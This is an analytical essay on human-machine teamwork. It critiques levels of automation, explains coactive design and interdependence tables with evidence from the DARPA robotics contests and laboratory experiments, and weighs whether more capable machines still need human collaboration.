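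Outside these documents the older way of speaking continued. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine cited the 2012 report and still called the Predator "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems", the picture the task force had tried to get rid of. In 2017 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, wrote of giving unmanned systems "higher levels of autonomy". The word "levels" survived in American defence writing as a loose way of saying "more", which does little harm unless somebody uses it to set a budget or a deadline.

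The Pentagon's weapons policy uses categories in a way the task force did not consider. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, four months after the Board's report, and revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the Board's second study noted that the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons but requires their developers to go through a much more rigorous review.

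Most of the objections to levels don't apply to these categories, because they concern one decision, as the title of Sheridan and Verplank's table did in 1978, and because officials can use them to determine what to do next. The categories show little about how well the operator and the weapon work together. An operator who has five seconds to accept a target that the software proposes has formally selected it, much as the Patriot crews formally controlled their missiles. The directive separately requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't quantify "appropriate", so reviewers have to judge each weapon together with the people who will use it.

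## Designing for interdependence, and the tests of it

Judging a machine together with its operator requires a list of what each will need from the other. Coactive design is the critics' method for making that list and building a machine from it. Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2010, in a paper whose title includes the principle that interdependence must shape autonomy.

In coactive design, engineers first decide which parts of the work the person and the machine might help each other with, and those decisions determine the machine's software as well as its screen. Engineers usually decide what the machine should do alone, build that, and then add a screen so that a person can supervise it. For example, if nurses are to keep a hospital robot out of a crowded corridor, its route-planning program has to show them the route before the robot sets off and find another if they reject it.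 If an engineer leaves this until the end, the program may produce only steering commands and give nurses nothing they can read or change.

### Seeing, anticipating and steering

In their 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues identify three properties that partners need from each other. Observability means that a party makes visible the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means that others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. Directability means that the party and its partners can influence each other's actions. Influence includes advice and warnings as well as commands, so a robot directs its operator when it warns her that its battery is low.

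Each property depends on both parties. A warning light doesn't make a robot observable if the operator doesn't know what it means, and a predictable robot is little help to someone who ignores its next move. The ten challenges of 2004 required only that people be able to direct machines, and the 2014 definition adds that machines be able to direct people.

More of a property isn't always better. For example, an operator who receives every sensor reading may miss the one that matters. Johnson and colleagues therefore tell designers to provide only as much of each property as they need to support the relationships they have chosen.

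Other researchers had described the same needs in other terms. In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, did not always know why it made a decision, and could not control some of its actions. Johnson and colleagues match these complaints to the three properties. The match is their own interpretation, but the complaints are still some evidence for these needs because Stubbs and her co-authors were not trying to support coactive design.

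### Colouring in the table

The designer's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The analyst starts with an ordinary task breakdown and writes beside each subtask the capacities it requires, such as seeing an object, deciding where to grip it or having the strength to lift it. The remaining columns cover the ways in which the team could do the work. In one arrangement the robot performs the subtask and the operator supports it, and in another they swap. The analyst then colours each cell:

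| Colour | For the party doing the work | For a party that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to help, or the work can't be done |
| Red | Has no capacity | Can't help |

The colours mean different things in the two columns. Green in the left column means the performer needs no help, and red in the right column means no partner can provide it. The analyst then reads across each row, looking for a performer who lacks something a partner has, an unreliable performer whose mistakes a partner could catch, or two parties who can both do the job and might do it better together.

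Each relationship the designer decides to support leads to specific requirements. Fong's vehicle, which sent its operator a picture when it was unsure about an obstacle, would be yellow for judging obstacles, and so would the operator's support. For the operator to help, she has to see the obstacle (observability), her answer has to change what the vehicle does (directability), and she has to be able to count on the vehicle asking before it drives on (predictability). Fong's handheld display met these requirements, but other designs could have too. Johnson and colleagues expect choosing between such designs to remain more an art than a science.

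The colours are also coarse. A robot that recognises an object 60% of the time and one that recognises it 99.9% of the time are both yellow, although most designers would leave the second unchanged. The colours record only capacity, so none represents a robot that can enter an operating theatre but needs permission to do so.

The table's size could also be a problem. With two parties who might each take the lead, it has four columns to colour. With five it has 25, so an analyst assessing 30 capacities would have to fill in 750 cells. An analyst can shrink the table by letting a column represent a role instead of an individual, but this treats everybody in the role as alike.

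### Picking up a hose

The group's main demonstration comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest that DARPA held in June 2013 as the first round of a competition for disaster-response robots. Every team remotely operated the same virtual humanoid, Atlas, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The three tasks were to cross mud, hills and debris; to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve; and to get into a car, drive it and get out. Each task had five versions that the teams had not seen, and they had 30 minutes for each version. DARPA also limited how much data teams could exchange with the robot, to encourage them to automate.

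Johnson belonged to the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which accepted a penalty for sending more data so that its operator could take part in the work. To pick up the hose, the robot had to walk to it, position a hand, grasp it and lift it. The team's table led to different decisions about different parts of this:

- **Balancing while walking.** With half a second's delay the operator could contribute little, so the team put a great deal of work into making the walking software reliable.
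- **Recognising the hose.** The operator found this easy and the robot couldn't do it, so the team did not write a program for it.
- **Positioning the hand.** Either could do it and neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both, and let each help the other.
- **Checking the grasp.** The robot had no way of doing this, so the operator needed a view of the hand and the hose.

That last requirement was hard to meet with the robot's own camera, because the robot's hand hides the hose when grasping it from a table. The team built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times during the hose runs and gave 87% of commands through this view.

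The operator told the robot where the hose was by dragging a virtual hose onto the real hose's image in the model. If the robot's estimate of its own position was slightly wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. The operator also moved virtual arms to where the real arms should go, and the virtual arms turned red if the robot could not reach that position.

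The operator used the virtual arms for 99% of arm commands and an older method, which controlled each joint separately, for the other 1%. Without the older method, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs, so usage figures alone would have been a bad guide to which controls to keep.

The team also tried three ways of automating the grasp and lift. The first played back a recording of a successful sequence of movements. It failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it while the whole sequence played. The second ran the script one step at a time and showed each movement in advance. The operator could see a bad grasp coming but could only abort the script and start a new one. The third let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

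The team used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Across all 50 there were about 45 pauses to check the robot's work and 35 corrections. Eight scripts still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight by retrying, adjusting or using another method. If a run needs all ten of its scripts and failures are independent, the observed failure rate of 16% implies that about 17% of runs (0.84^10) would have succeeded without these recoveries.

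The story gives weaker support for the table as a way of predicting problems. Johnson and colleagues write that the table indicated what might go wrong with the first script, and that it did go wrong. Yet the team built that script anyway and gave up on it only after "many frustrating failures". The group had complained that automation levels leave designers to proceed by trial and error, but here the coactive designers did much the same. The table may have helped them see what to change after a version failed, which would still be valuable, but it did not prevent them from building the versions that failed.

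It did save the team work elsewhere, since they spent none of their nine months of preparation on hose recognition. Johnson and colleagues justify this by saying that a hose-recognition program would "never be as reliable as the human", which is a bold prediction about computer vision. The decision didn't depend on that prediction, since the operator was available and the deadline was close. They also stress that the colours describe one stage of a project and have to change as the design does.

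### Footsteps on a list and in a table

Walking shows how the table differs from a list of levels. The ten levels can describe how a robot and its operator choose footsteps. At level 1 the operator places every step. At level 4 the robot suggests a path, at level 5 it walks the path once the operator approves, and at level 7 it walks and tells the operator afterward. A designer picks one level, or different levels for different terrain.

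In a 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues first tried to describe what the levels of automation leave out. They took level 6 and listed what the person and the computer rely on each other for at every step. For example, a person who has to approve an action needs to know the computer's reasons and how confident it is. The computer needs the approval and any constraints on how it may act.

The later table might describe Atlas walking to the hose over rough ground as follows. The first and last rows are based on what the team reported, and the ratings in the other two are illustrative.

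| Required capacity | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the hose is | Red | Orange | A virtual hose that the operator can place and move |
| Judging whether the ground is safe | Yellow | Yellow | A view of the ground from several angles |
| Choosing the footsteps | Yellow | Yellow | Planned steps that the operator can see and move before the robot takes them |
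| Keeping its balance | Yellow | Red | Better walking software, since the operator can't help |

Two robots at level 5 could differ in every cell of the last column. One might show its planned steps on the image of the ground, while the other shows only a button marked "approve". The table also shows why raising or lowering the level would not improve the robot's balance.

Giving each row its own level, as Endsley would, still wouldn't record whether the other party could help. IHMC's operators relied on that option. They left the robot largely alone on flat ground and became more involved on difficult ground, without needing a major switch between modes.

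The table shows a designer which arrangements are possible but, unlike a list of levels, doesn't specify which one the robot will use when it reaches a pile of rubble. Somebody still has to decide whether the robot waits for approval there or walks on unless the operator objects, which is a choice between level 5 and level 6.

### Blocks World for Teams

The group had already run a laboratory experiment on why autonomy alone might not be enough. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, used the computer game Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each moved a figure around nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room. The agent made no mistakes in carrying out its tasks.

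Each of the 24 participants, students at Delft University of Technology, played with four versions of the agent:

| Version | What the agent did by itself | What the person decided for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One action at a time, such as going to a room | Everything |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as going to a room and entering it | Everything, with fewer commands |
| 3 | Found or delivered a block of a given colour, choosing which rooms to search | Which colour, and whether to find or deliver it |
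| 4 | The whole task | Nothing, after the order to start |

Johnson and colleagues criticize levels of automation, but they needed an ordered scale to test their own claim. They ranked the versions by Sheridan and Verplank's levels and by how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being useful.

They expected two opposing effects. As the agent did more, the person would have less work managing it but would also find it harder to know what it was doing, a problem they call opacity. At some point the added opacity would outweigh the saved work, so version 4 would not give the best results.

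The participants' rankings confirmed both effects. With each increase in autonomy, they found the agent less demanding but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were far too strong to put down to chance. Fifteen of the 24 thought version 3 performed best, and only four chose version 4. Participants also preferred to play with version 3 again. Some gave "low burden" as a reason, although version 4 needed fewer commands. Keeping track of an agent may therefore be a burden too.

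The results for speed were weaker. Average completion times improved up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If autonomy had no effect on speed, differences at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in five. Johnson and colleagues add that version 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 of 24), but this is weak evidence because there were four versions. If all four were equally fast, version 4 would fail to come first for 18 of the 24 participants on average, and for 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

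The mistakes are better evidence. With version 4, the person and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same colour at the same time, which wasted effort because the team needed only one of each. This hardly ever happened with the other versions. The agent also got in the person's way at doors far more often with version 4. Of the ten blocks that people lost or delivered in the wrong order, five were in games with version 4 and three in games with version 1, but ten in 96 games is too few to say much.

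The agent also spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team did not get faster, and the number of rooms the players entered and blocks they delivered hardly changed.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it never tested coactive design. Johnson and colleagues varied how much the agent did, but deliberately left out any support for coordination except a report when the agent finished a task. The results therefore show that autonomy without coordination can waste effort, but not that better coordination would have fixed the problem. Testing that would have required a fifth version that does the whole task and also announces "I'm fetching the red block", and perhaps a sixth that lets the person answer "leave red to me".

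Those two extra versions would also show which missing property caused the errors. Johnson and colleagues blame opacity, but a person playing with version 4 could neither see what the agent was doing nor redirect it. Either limitation could explain why the person and the agent fetched the same block.

In a second study, reported in the 2015 workshop paper *RT4T* by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, twelve people played the same game in teams of two to eight and could talk to each other. Some must have played in more than one team, since one team of each size listed would need 28 players. About 60% of what they said concerned where blocks were or how the work was going, and this share rose as the order of the blocks became more complicated. They could have finished without saying any of it, so these are soft relationships in the sense of the 2014 paper. Johnson and colleagues take the frequency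 of such talk as a sign of its importance. But people also talk when it doesn't help, and the paper does not compare the times of teams that talked more with those of teams that talked less.

The same paper sums up the first experiment as showing that performance eventually declined as autonomy increased, "in time, in error rates, and in user rankings". The claim about time is too strong, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.20 for that result about a page earlier.

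### The contest results

IHMC won the 2013 contest with 52 of a possible 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34. DARPA had chosen 26 teams from eight countries, but the published results list only the top nine. Case Western University was ninth with 23 points.

Every team had the same virtual robot, tasks and minimum delay, so a better machine or an easier course cannot explain the margin. IHMC and Worcester each fell 12 times and earned nearly the same credit for unused time, so the winners did not simply fall less or work faster. Johnson and colleagues attribute the winning score to recovering from trouble. In one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and the jolt moved the robot in its seat, which made the automatic method of shifting into reverse fail. The operator could see what was wrong and changed gear another way.

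The contest also penalized teams for sending data, which Johnson and colleagues treat as a coordination cost. On the contest's bandwidth measure, where higher is better, IHMC scored 95 for data sent to the robot, compared with 99 for Worcester and 77 for MIT, so its penalty for keeping the operator involved was small. The measure did not count the operator's attention, which is the coordination cost of most concern in the theory of joint activity. The operator paused scripts about 45 times in the hose task alone, and nobody reported how tiring that was or whether the same person could have managed two robots. The 2014 paper discusses controlling such costs only in a footnote, which suggests that the table helps designers put their effort where it is most likely to be useful.

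One win by one team is weak evidence about a design method. IHMC's programmers may have been better than the others, and they spent a lot of effort on walking software, which the table showed they needed but which they still had to write themselves. The people who invented the method also used it, belonged to the winning team and wrote up the result. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same displays without coactive design. The 2015 workshop paper points out that two robots can both finish a course in five minutes when one is slow and well steered and the other is fast but badly steered. You can't tell them apart by time alone, and for the same reason you can't tell from IHMC's 52 points how much the table helped.

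*Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork* (2014) later turned the experience into advice for designers, with examples from the same challenge. It is a companion to the essay on the seven myths, written by the same four people with Feltovich, and does not report a second test.

The final round, in June 2015 in Pomona, California, used real robots. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and DARPA ranked them by time. KAIST, from South Korea, finished in about 44 minutes, IHMC in about 50 and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue in about 55. IHMC's second place shows that it could also succeed outside a simulator. But the teams no longer all used the same robot. KAIST's could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it much less likely to fall, and that alone might account for its six-minute lead over IHMC. We therefore cannot tell from these results how much of the difference came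 from the teamwork and how much from the robot.

Researchers who had not designed any of the systems also watched the operators. Yanco and colleagues (2015) studied the December 2013 trials, and Norton and colleagues (2017) did a similar study of 20 of the 23 teams at the finals. Norton and colleagues recorded how each team controlled its robot and combined its sensor data, then compared this with the team's time, attempts and serious mistakes. Teams tended to do better when they balanced what the operator did against what the robot could do, and when they combined data from several sensors in displays with more than one point of view.

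This is the most useful evidence from the contests, because it covers many teams and its authors had no stake in coactive design. It agrees with IHMC's experience of the movable view in 2013. But the findings are correlations among 20 teams that differed in many other ways, including money and hardware, and a well-funded team can afford both a good display and a good robot. They support designing for the operator and the robot together, but they don't show that a team needs an interdependence table to do it.

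A direct test would be fairly cheap in a simulator. Teams of similarly skilled engineers would design controls for the same robot and task in the same number of weeks, half using the table and half using a list of levels or no method at all. Other people would then operate the robot with each set of controls while researchers recorded their mistakes, recoveries and workload. The study would need many teams because it tests a design method, and each team produces only one design.

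### Later uses

These ideas have spread more widely than they have been tested. A report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, draws on work by Klein, Johnson and their colleagues in its requirements for teams of people and machines. These include mutual predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect one another. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) asked artificial intelligence researchers to consider teamwork when deciding which abilities to build and how, rather than adding it as one more ability.

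Johnson has also worked on getting from the table to working software. Slides by Johnson and colleagues at IHMC present joint activity graphs, which represent a task's structure, the process of carrying it out and the points at which the parties might interact. Every member of a team runs the same graph and works out its own part from the information it has. The slides compare these graphs with three common ways of programming robot behaviour, all listed as designed for a single agent. The graphs address a weakness of the table, which can't stop a programmer from writing a script that shuts the operator out. But the comparison only lists features and gives no results from using the graphs.

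In aviation, SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) starts from the same concern as coactive design. It predicts that AI tools will change how people work with the systems around them, and recommends that designers consider the need for coordination as early as possible. Its list of terms includes both the critics' "observability, predictability and directability" and the term they wanted to replace, "level of automation".

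## Whether a machine able to do the whole job still depends on others

An interdependence table shows what a robot can and can't do at one stage of a project, but engineers can later improve the robot. IHMC's operator had to find the hose because the robot couldn't. If the robot could find the hose, check its own grasp and recover from its own mistakes, the operator might have nothing left to do. Bradshaw and colleagues argue against this conclusion in discussing two of their seven myths. The fifth myth is that a machine no longer needs to collaborate with people once it reaches full autonomy, and the seventh is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

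The critics trace the fifth myth to the settings in which early researchers worked. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run spacecraft on distant planetary missions, where a command from Earth would arrive too late to deal with an urgent fault. Leaving people out of the loop made sense there. But they say later researchers pursued complete independence as a "holy grail" even where people were close at hand.

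Bradshaw and his co-authors think few colleagues on a busy team could be more trouble than one who can do every task alone but can't coordinate with anybody. They also point out that experts had crucial roles in nearly all the hardest deployments up to 2013, including drones, Mars rovers and disaster robots. But those machines all had serious limits, so the cases don't show what a much better machine would need. Bradshaw and his co-authors reply that the experts were not there only to make up for those limits, because joint work was, "or should have been", part of the mission. The phrase "or should have been" makes this a claim about what ought to have happened rather than what did.

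A single case in which full autonomy is undesirable would refute the seventh myth, that full autonomy is always desirable. The critics rely on their table of promised benefits and observed problems, but it mostly describes machines that did part of a job and left people the rest, so it is poor evidence about a machine that does everything. In 2012 Johnson and colleagues claimed more cautiously that simple tasks often benefit from automation but complex joint activity may not. Few engineers would defend the word "always", but many more would say that people's help loses its value as machines improve, which is harder to answer.

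### The challenge from capability

The challenge can be built from the critics' own definitions, which treat dependence as a missing capacity:

1. People and machines depend on each other in a job because one of them lacks something the job requires.
2. A capable enough machine lacks nothing the job requires.
3. Such a machine has nothing to coordinate with anyone, so the critique no longer applies to it.

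Johnson and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that some relationships exist because of permissions, and that soft interdependence, or optional help, "does not stem from a lack of capacity".

This reply gets weaker as machines improve, because help improves the work only if the helper notices or does something the machine would otherwise miss, and a better machine misses less. Soft relationships would then fade as the hard ones do, only later. A second worker would still be useful, since two can clear a building site faster than one, but that worker could be another copy of the machine.

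*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the challenge a mathematical form. The model compares the losses from decisions made by a person alone, an AI system alone, and a person using the AI's advice. It assumes that people make a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor may count a program's agreement as independent confirmation even though both read the same scan.

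Under that assumption, there is always a level of AI ability beyond which the AI alone does best. If the doctor and the program rely on largely the same information, she should step aside as soon as the program is better than she is. If their information overlaps less, the program has to be better than her by some margin, because she still contributes information it lacks. The paper concludes that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves.

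The conclusion depends on the person weighing the two sources incorrectly. In models of this kind, someone who weighed them correctly could not do worse on average by adding what she knows to the program's answer. A critic could therefore treat the threshold as a design problem and ask for a display that shows which evidence the program has already used. But a doctor must be paid for her time, and she will improve the program's decisions only slightly if she has almost no information that the program lacks.

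### When checking pays

A simple rule includes that cost. It pays to have a person check a machine's work when

error rate × cost of an error × chance that the person catches it > coordination cost

An imaginary firm uses a program to draft contracts. A mistake costs £1,000, a colleague who checks a draft has an even chance of spotting one, and each check takes £20 worth of attention. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, a check saves £50 on average, well above its cost. If only 1% do, it saves £5, which is £15 less than it costs. Checking breaks even when 4% of drafts contain a mistake.

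This supports the challenge, because a better program makes the colleague's check a waste of time. But the error rate is only one of the four quantities:

| Situation | Error rate | Cost of an error | Chance of catching it | Average saving per check | Worth £20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early program | 10% | £1,000 | 50% | £50 | Yes |
| Better program | 1% | £1,000 | 50% | £5 | No |
| Better program, larger contracts | 1% | £10,000 | 50% | £50 | Yes |
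| Better program, checking only the drafts it flags | 8% | £1,000 | 50% | £40 | Yes |
| Early program, inattentive checker | 10% | £1,000 | 10% | £10 | No |

The third row is what we would expect from Woods's law of stretched systems. A firm that finds its program reliable gives it bigger contracts, and checking becomes worthwhile again. In the fourth row, the program marks one draft in ten as doubtful, and those drafts contain 80% of the mistakes, so their error rate is 8%. Flagging doubtful drafts keeps the collaboration useful at an error rate that would otherwise end it. If the program improved another tenfold and flagged drafts in the same way, even checking the flagged drafts would save only £4 each.

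The last row shows a problem with valuing human oversight for its own sake. A checker who rarely finds mistakes tends to stop looking for them, and if she has only a 10% chance of catching one, the check isn't worth making even for the early program. Keeping her in the process would cost money and make the contracts look safer than they are.

### Which claims a better machine can overturn

The critics make an empirical claim about what machines can do, a conceptual claim about what work is, and a normative claim about who has authority. They don't always separate these claims, but a more capable machine could weaken each to a different extent.

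Under the sixth myth in their essay, Bradshaw and colleagues make the empirical claim that "for the foreseeable future" even the brightest machines will be less general than people in reasoning, adaptation, social skill and perception. Their wording allows that better machines can overturn this claim. Current AI models have already weakened it because they work on many kinds of task, though their abilities are still uneven. An engineer who rejects the fifth myth only because machines are narrow should expect to reconsider every few years.

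The conceptual claim is that a job is connected to other people's work. Someone requests the job, someone supplies what it needs, and someone uses the result. A machine that does the job perfectly still has to deliver the right thing to the right place at a time when the recipient can use it. Improving the machine cannot remove these links, because they are part of what makes the activity a job.

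Better machines can, however, come to depend on other machines instead of people. An insurance office might have one program that checks claims, another that pays them and a third that answers letters. The checking program then depends on the other two and no longer on a clerk. The critics' theory still applies, since it covers coordination among machines as well as with people, but it doesn't show that the clerk's job is safe. The office would still have obligations to its policyholders, but it could meet them without employing many people.

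The normative claim is that only people can be "problem holders", meaning that only they answer for consequences and decide how much authority to delegate to a machine. Greater skill doesn't change this. A surgeon who improves still needs the patient's consent to operate, and a hospital is still responsible for its dispensing machine even if the machine stops making mistakes.

The claim that people are responsible for a machine's work leaves open how closely anyone must watch it. A lift company is responsible for its lifts although its staff do not observe each journey. Someone who accepts the claim can therefore let a machine work alone all day, provided that a person or company will answer for the result. Lawmakers could still assign liability differently, but that would be their decision and not a consequence of the machine's ability.

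Greater capability makes the responsibility harder to carry out. If a machine's reasoning is far beyond that of the person who signs for it, she is in Woods's double-bind, answering for a decision she can't judge. The language of teamwork may make this worse. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites critics who say such language can give machines credit that belongs to people. If machines can get the credit, it becomes easier to let them take the blame too.

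### The case for teaming intelligence

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera go further than the 2013 essay. They think that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs collaborative skills. They call these skills "teaming intelligence", which covers knowing where the parties depend on each other, having the means to coordinate, and judging when to use them.

One of Johnson and Vera's examples is the littoral combat ship, a small American warship that its designers expected more or less to sail itself. It needed a crew of about 55, roughly a third the size of a frigate's. But the crew trained for 18 months instead of six and averaged 30 years old instead of 21, and the ship achieved only about a third of a frigate's mission goals. The Navy therefore got about the same output per sailor as on a frigate, from sailors who took three times as long to train. Johnson and Vera blame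 designers who did not consider people part of the system, though they admit having no data on how much effort went into teamwork. The ship's automation also did only part of the work, so the case is better evidence about partly capable machines than about very capable ones.

A planning program for NASA's Mars rovers is a better test of their claim, because it already outperformed people at the central calculation. Engineers entered hundreds of activities and constraints, pressed a button marked "Plan All" and received a schedule that fitted in as much science as possible. They called the program "the blender" and nearly discarded it before the rovers landed. It had moved everything around, so they could hardly check or change the plan, and they couldn't express every constraint the way the scientists understood it.

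The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and decided that this would treat only the symptom. They and the program's developers then wrote an algorithm that improved the plan while changing the engineers' choices as little as possible. The engineers could then make plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA used the program on later Mars missions and for the crew of the International Space Station. More computing power would not have fixed the first version, because it optimised a goal that its users could only partly write down.

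Johnson and Vera conclude that projects aimed at full automation end in collaboration, and even the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, seems to fit that pattern. The first model bumped around a room at random. A later one mapped the room and planned a route, which let it show its owner where it had cleaned and how long it would take. These features make the owner's life easier, but neither model requires her to collaborate with it beyond switching it on and emptying it.

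The claim that "more intelligence needs more teamwork" is plausible if it means that people give better machines jobs that affect more of other people's work, so that a failure to coordinate does more damage. The rover planner fits this reading. If the claim means that people have to supervise a machine more closely as it improves, the checking rule shows that it is generally false.

Johnson and Vera also argue that machine intelligence differs fundamentally from human intelligence and shows no sign of converging with it, so the two can correct each other's mistakes. They cite "centaur chess", in which average players working with computers have sometimes beaten grandmasters. But for this difference to help, the person also has to spot the program's wrong moves without overruling its right ones, and a stronger program makes fewer wrong moves. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker* mentions research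 in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

In 2019 Johnson and Vera saw evidence for the value of teamwork in a comparison of two car companies. Tesla, which designed for an active driver, had sold cars for years, while Waymo, which had tried to do without one, had no commercial product. Waymo now sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which undermines the comparison. A passenger still chooses the destination, which supports the conceptual claim that the machine depends on others, but this is much less dependence than they had in mind.

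Cohen, Grosz and two colleagues, who study teamwork between people and computers, replied in the same magazine with *The Case for Teamwork* (2019). They welcomed the article but objected that its argument was not new, and was less neglected than it suggested, because they and others had been making it for three decades. Johnson and Vera answered that they were addressing engineers who "still do not get it". The exchange was about novelty, and neither side agreed with the engineers who expect better machines to make teamwork unnecessary.

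### Two jobs

The trouble with the rover planner came from the difference between a fixed goal and one that people are still working out. That difference matters more than how hard the job is. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recommending delegation for well-understood, self-contained tasks and closer ways of working where the necessary knowledge is still tacit or the task needs several perspectives.

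The fifth myth is close to the truth for a job like matching a company's 40,000 payments to invoices. The goal is fixed before the work starts, and anyone can check the result against the bank's records. A capable program can do the matching overnight, and another program can check it for almost nothing. The company has to supply the files and use the results, and a director still signs the accounts, but nobody has to work alongside the program.

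However, the check must test what the company wants. If the company pays a fraudster's false invoice, the payment will still match the invoice. A person who knows the suppliers might notice the fraud, which would be a reason for collaboration, but a program with access to the right records might also detect it, and that would only be a reason for a better program.

Suppose a couple asks an architect for a bigger kitchen. Over three meetings, she learns that they mainly want to sit together while one of them cooks, and that removing a wall would do this better than an extension. The couple discover this themselves only by reacting to her sketches, so neither she nor a machine in her place could get a finished goal from them at the start.

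Even if a machine knew enough about people to predict what the couple will want after the third meeting, and delivered it, they would still have to recognise the design as what they want and agree to pay for it. The prediction might often be right, and some clients would gladly skip the meetings, but a forecast of the couple's agreement doesn't commit them. The checking rule doesn't settle how much talk they need either, because it assumes a standard for telling a correct result from an error, and here the couple set the standard as they go.

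A better machine would still change this collaboration. If it could draw a complete design in a minute, the couple could react to ten designs in an evening instead of three sketches in a month. To do the whole job, the machine would have to be good at asking questions, showing designs and revising them, so the ability it needs includes skill in joint activity. The couple would remain in the process because it is their house, but the architect might not.

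### Whether the claim rules anything out

If every machine and every person depends on others, saying that a particular machine does is uninformative. The critics are open to this objection because they define full autonomy so strictly that even the US Navy SEAL in their example falls short of it. Under that definition, no engineer could disprove their conclusion that full autonomy is barely possible.

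Research on human-AI teams has a similar problem. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments, finds no discussion in the literature of what interdependence means in practice, and asks whether researchers apply the definition of a team too widely. Applying it more strictly would exclude 25 (46%) of the studies the review analysed.

Coactive design has a partial answer. In Johnson and colleagues' table, a red cell for the supporting party means that a part of the work involves no interdependence, so a claim that a particular part of a job depends on others can be wrong. One such claim is that without the pharmacist's approval, this machine will give more patients the wrong dose. The claim is specific about who is needed, when, and what harm would follow without them, and a hospital could test it in a trial.

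The general claim that even a machine able to do the whole job depends on others is true, and it would matter to someone who had forgotten it, such as a navy that planned a ship's crew without asking who would maintain the machines. But it is too general to determine how people and machines should share a particular job. A hospital deciding whether the pharmacist should approve every dose needs to know how often the machine is wrong, how much harm a wrong dose does and how many errors the pharmacist would catch.

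## The record of AI agents that carry out long tasks

Companies and researchers have begun to publish records of how often AI agents make mistakes. These agents are language models that use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to do a job in many steps. Bradshaw and colleagues had no such agents to study in 2013. Most of the records cover software and AI research, where an agent can now work for hours without human input.

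Whether people have dropped out of a job depends on which part of it we look at. Suppose an online shop is losing customers because its checkout is slow:

| Stage | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Somebody decides that the slow checkout matters more than the other complaints |
| Specifying | The payment page must load within a second and keep every way of paying |
| Executing | A programmer rewrites the page |
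| Checking | A tester tries it with different cards and browsers |
| Fitting the result in | The shop switches to the new page once the warehouse's software can read its orders |

An agent could do all of the rewriting and leave the other four stages to people. The stages also overlap, because a programmer often learns what the specification should have said by trying to meet it.

### People and AI against the better of the two

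The broadest evidence against the critics comes from laboratory experiments. In a preregistered analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to the abstract of the journal version, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024).

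This comparison is demanding because it measures a person and a program together against whichever does better alone. If a radiologist finds 70% of tumours, a program finds 85% and the two together find 80%, the result counts against the combination, even though the radiologist did better with the program. A hospital that had only radiologists would gain by giving them the program, but it would gain more by using the program alone. The critics tend to overlook that possibility.

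The critics could fairly reply that they expected this result. Woods's physician, who either always overrides the program or stops judging its answers, would form a team that does worse than its better member, and an average over 106 experiments mixes good designs with bad ones. But if teams usually do worse than their better member, anybody who proposes a team has to show that it is an exception.

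MIT Sloan, the authors' own business school, reports two exceptions. Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI system and on creating content, but they often fell short on decisions. The first exception should worry the critics, because there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves. The second supports their case better, because people who are writing or drawing often work out what they want by reacting to drafts, as the couple with the kitchen did.

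The experiments cover only part of a job. To compare a person, a program and the two working together, a researcher has to give all three the same task and score them by the same standard. The goal and the specification are therefore settled in advance, and the answer doesn't have to fit into anyone else's work. The finding is therefore about carrying out a task and checking the result. It is also about old systems, since the studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library.

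### A year's work in eleven days

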